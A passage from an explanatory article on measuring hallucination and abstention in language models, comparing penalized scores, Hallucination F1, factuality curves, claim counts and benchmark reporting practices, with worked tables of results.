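| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the scoring was stated, the check helped at every penalty, so a developer would have a reason to adopt it. But the small gains at a penalty of 0 came from choosing the better answer when the two disagreed, instead of declining to answer, because abstaining has no benefit when errors aren't penalized.

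Asking the same questions with different instructions can also reveal lost content. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong when the prompt told it to make its best guess, compared with 16.0% and 20.8% when the prompt didn't mention scoring. By abstaining more often without the instruction to guess, it lost about 6 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones. When told to guess, it also overtook o4-mini, which got 20.2% right under the same instruction.

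If a model ignores the stated penalty, as many did in the experiments described earlier, testing it again with a different penalty adds little. Its shares of right and wrong answers stay the same, so a reader can calculate its score at any penalty from a single run. Extra runs also cost money. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 on their experiment with the four models.

### Choosing the penalties

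The main weakness of this proposal is that the penalties are arbitrary. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it doesn't specify by how much, and researchers choose very different values. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) gives 4 points for a right answer and deducts 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one, so a model should answer only if it is more than 11%, 20% or 33% confident, respectively. On an ordinary four-option question, a blind guess would beat abstaining under the two milder penalties. The test removes the correct option without telling the model, so a model that guesses because it assumes one option is right may be following the stated rule correctly.

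Publishing scores at several penalties lets readers choose the one that suits them, but averaging those scores removes that choice. The scale also affects how large the differences between models look. Moon reports some results on two scales, one where abstaining earns 0 and one where it earns the threshold t, because on the second the possible gain over always abstaining shrinks as t rises. At a penalty of 9, where t is 0.9, the cautious model scores 0.045 and the bold one 0 on the first scale, but they score 0.9045 and 0.9 on the second.

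An average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is not neutral either. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence c is above the threshold, and Y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the scale where abstaining earns t, its average score is

(1 + Y)/2 − (Y − c)²/2

The average over thresholds equals a term that depends only on whether the answer is right, minus half the Brier score. It gives a threshold of 5% the same weight as one of 95%, which few medical users would accept.

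Evaluators can at least test whether the ranking of models changes with how much credit they give each outcome. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents hold back from actions they shouldn't take. In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it took no harmful action but also didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. The main score counts these runs as failures because the user gets nothing to act on. Giving them half credit barely changed the order of the 17 models (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means the same order). Full credit lowered the correlation to 0.809 and raised one model's main score by 24.1 percentage points.

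### Hallucination F1

A score can also count the right answers that a mitigation method loses. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, compare a modified model with the model it came from, question by question. If C is the number of right answers, X the number of wrong ones and W the number of questions that the original model got right but the new one declines, then

precision = C / (C + X)

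recall = C / (C + W)

Hallucination F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to 2C / (2C + X + W).

Altinisik and colleagues used it to evaluate VeriFY, a method that trains a model to draft an answer, ask itself a checking question, answer the original question again and abstain if its two answers conflict. They compared it with knowledge probing, which trains a model to refuse questions it used to get wrong, and with self-consistency, which abstains when sampled answers disagree. The table shows results per 100 TriviaQA questions for two open models. It uses the version of VeriFY that doesn't train the model to imitate any step up to the last false answer. The researchers left the untrained models' F1 blank because nobody knows which of those models' refusals were justified. The table counts no lost answers for the untrained models because they are the baseline.

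| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost | Hallucination F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0 | 87.5 |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 86.4 |
| Self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 90.4 |
| VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 91.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 79.9 | 14.8 | 0 | 91.5 |
| Knowledge probing | 70.2 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 88.5 |
| Self-consistency | 58.4 | 2.1 | 21.5 | 83.2 |
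| VeriFY | 75.8 | 9.7 | 5.3 | 91.0 |

VeriFY has the highest score on Gemma, where it removed 12 wrong answers and only about 2 right ones. Knowledge probing scores slightly below the untrained model there. On Llama, the untrained model has the highest score, so by this measure none of the methods was worth using.

The Llama result depends on the F1 formula, which penalizes a wrong answer and a lost right answer equally. Under this formula, declining a question raises the score only if the chance of being right is below half the current F1, or about 46% here. For a user who sets the penalty at 3, self-consistency is the best choice on Llama despite having the lowest F1. It scores 52, compared with 47 for VeriFY and 36 for the untrained model.

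Hallucination F1 also can't be used to compare models with different origins, such as GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. It counts a question as known if the original model got it right at least once, so declining to repeat a lucky guess counts as a loss. Like G_dis, it misses answers that a model learns in training but then declines to give.

### Curves for long answers

For long answers, a developer can plot factuality against informativeness at several settings and see whether one method's curve lies above another's. Gong and colleagues did this for biographies, using the factuality levels that users could request as the settings. Comparing the curves shows whether a method improved the tradeoff or only moved along it, and it doesn't require choosing a penalty for omissions.

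Drawing a curve of errors against coverage requires a setting that changes how much the model says, and models trained to abstain usually lack one. Evaluators of short answers often summarize the curve by the area under it, but the area weights every level of coverage equally, including levels at which no developer would release a product.

Researchers also lack an agreed measure of informativeness. Gong and colleagues count all facts, right or wrong, in their plots, but their introduction defines informativeness as the number of supported facts relative to text length. These definitions can rank answers in opposite orders. Suppose the earlier biography with 20 claims, 14 of them true, takes 240 words, and its shortened version with 8 claims, 7 of them true, takes 80. The original is more informative by the first measure but less informative by the second, with about 5.8 true claims per 100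 words against 8.8 for the shortened version.

| Measure | Original | Shortened |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 20 | 8 |
| Supported claims | 14 | 7 |
| Supported claims per 100 words | 5.8 | 8.8 |

The original is more informative by the first two measures and the shortened version by the third. A measure based on length favours terse writing, and one based on counts favours padding.

### Claim counts beside precision

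The simplest proposal, from Amatya and colleagues in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, is to publish relevance-aware scores along with claim counts and abstention rates. Their results on Alpaca-Fact, the set of general factual requests, show why the additional numbers are needed.

| | Untrained | FactGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| F1@K | 0.615 | 0.626 |
| Supported claims per answer | 19.9 | 17.6 |
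| Supported claims per answer, relevant only | 15.9 | 13.2 |
| Precision, relevant claims only | 49.1% | 47.1% |

Precision and F1@K both rose slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. The answers lost more than two supported claims each, and precision fell once the evaluators removed irrelevant claims. These results suggest that the method made answers shorter without making them more accurate.

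Counts show how much content a method removed, but not whether the missing claims mattered to the reader. They also don't produce a ranking, so a developer who wants to announce one number can choose the most flattering one.

### Who uses these measures

Adoption of these measures is uneven. OpenAI published the shares of right, wrong and declined answers on SimpleQA for GPT-5. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score, according to Kalai and colleagues, as do Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience benchmark and TruthRL. Kalai and colleagues think this score's implied confidence threshold of 50% doesn't suit every situation, but is arguably better than the usual 0%. They also cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3, which used accuracy as the headline figure for SimpleQA, though the test's designers didn't intend this.

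A few established benchmarks give some weight to uncertainty. HELM, a large collection of tests, includes questions about stereotypes where the right answer is "I don't know", but puts them on its safety leaderboard rather than its main one. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy. Calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that gives only false answers, each with 0% confidence, is perfectly calibrated.

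The other proposals appear mainly in research papers, such as those for stated thresholds (Moon), risk–coverage curves (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) and claim counts (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues). Altinisik and colleagues use Hallucination F1 to evaluate their method. In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests "on the side" is not enough unless the main scoreboards change too.

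### A worked reporting table

Three very different methods could halve a model's error rate, from 40 wrong answers per 100 questions to 20. One declines questions at random, one declines mostly those the model would have got wrong, and one teaches the model new answers. In the table, the filter row shows how many errors the untrained model would make if a confidence filter let through the same number of answers.

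| Per 100 questions | Untrained | Answers less | Chooses better | Knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Right | 60 | 30 | 52 | 80 |
| Declined | 0 | 50 | 28 | 0 |
| Right, as a share of attempted | 60% | 60% | 72% | 80% |
| Right answers lost by declining | – | 30 | 8 | 0 |
| Declined questions the untrained model got wrong | – | 40% | 71% | – |
| Answers corrected minus answers spoiled | – | 0 | 0 | 20 |
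| Wrong answers from a filter at the same coverage | – | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| Score at a penalty of 1 | 20 | 10 | 32 | 60 |
| Score at a penalty of 3 | −60 | −30 | −8 | 20 |
| Hallucination F1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The number of wrong answers doesn't distinguish the methods. The share of declined questions that the untrained model got wrong shows how well a method chooses which questions to decline. For the method that only answers less, this share is 40%, the same as the untrained model's error rate, so it declines no better than chance. The number of corrected answers shows whether training added knowledge, provided the test questions weren't in the training data. The filter row shows whether a method is worth using instead of the filter. The method that chooses better makes 4 fewer errors than the filter, and the one that only answers less makes 8 more.

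At a penalty of 3, declining at random improves the penalized score from −60 to −30, because it halves the loss. Declining everything would score 0, which is higher than the scores in three of the four columns. A table of penalized scores should therefore include a system that always abstains.

Methods that behave differently can still have the same right, wrong and declined counts. The counts for the method that chooses better (52, 20 and 28) could also come from a method that corrects 10 wrong answers, then declines 18 questions the untrained model got right and 10 it got wrong. Only 36% of the declined questions would then be ones the untrained model got wrong, which is worse than chance, and the Hallucination F1 would be 0.73 instead of 0.79. Readers can detect this only if the developer publishes the untrained model's result on each question.

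For long answers, a developer could use the same rows for claims instead of questions. The table would also need a row for claims that became less specific, such as a date that changes from "12 March 1931" to "1931", and another for claims that gained a hedge, because these claims are neither kept nor withheld.
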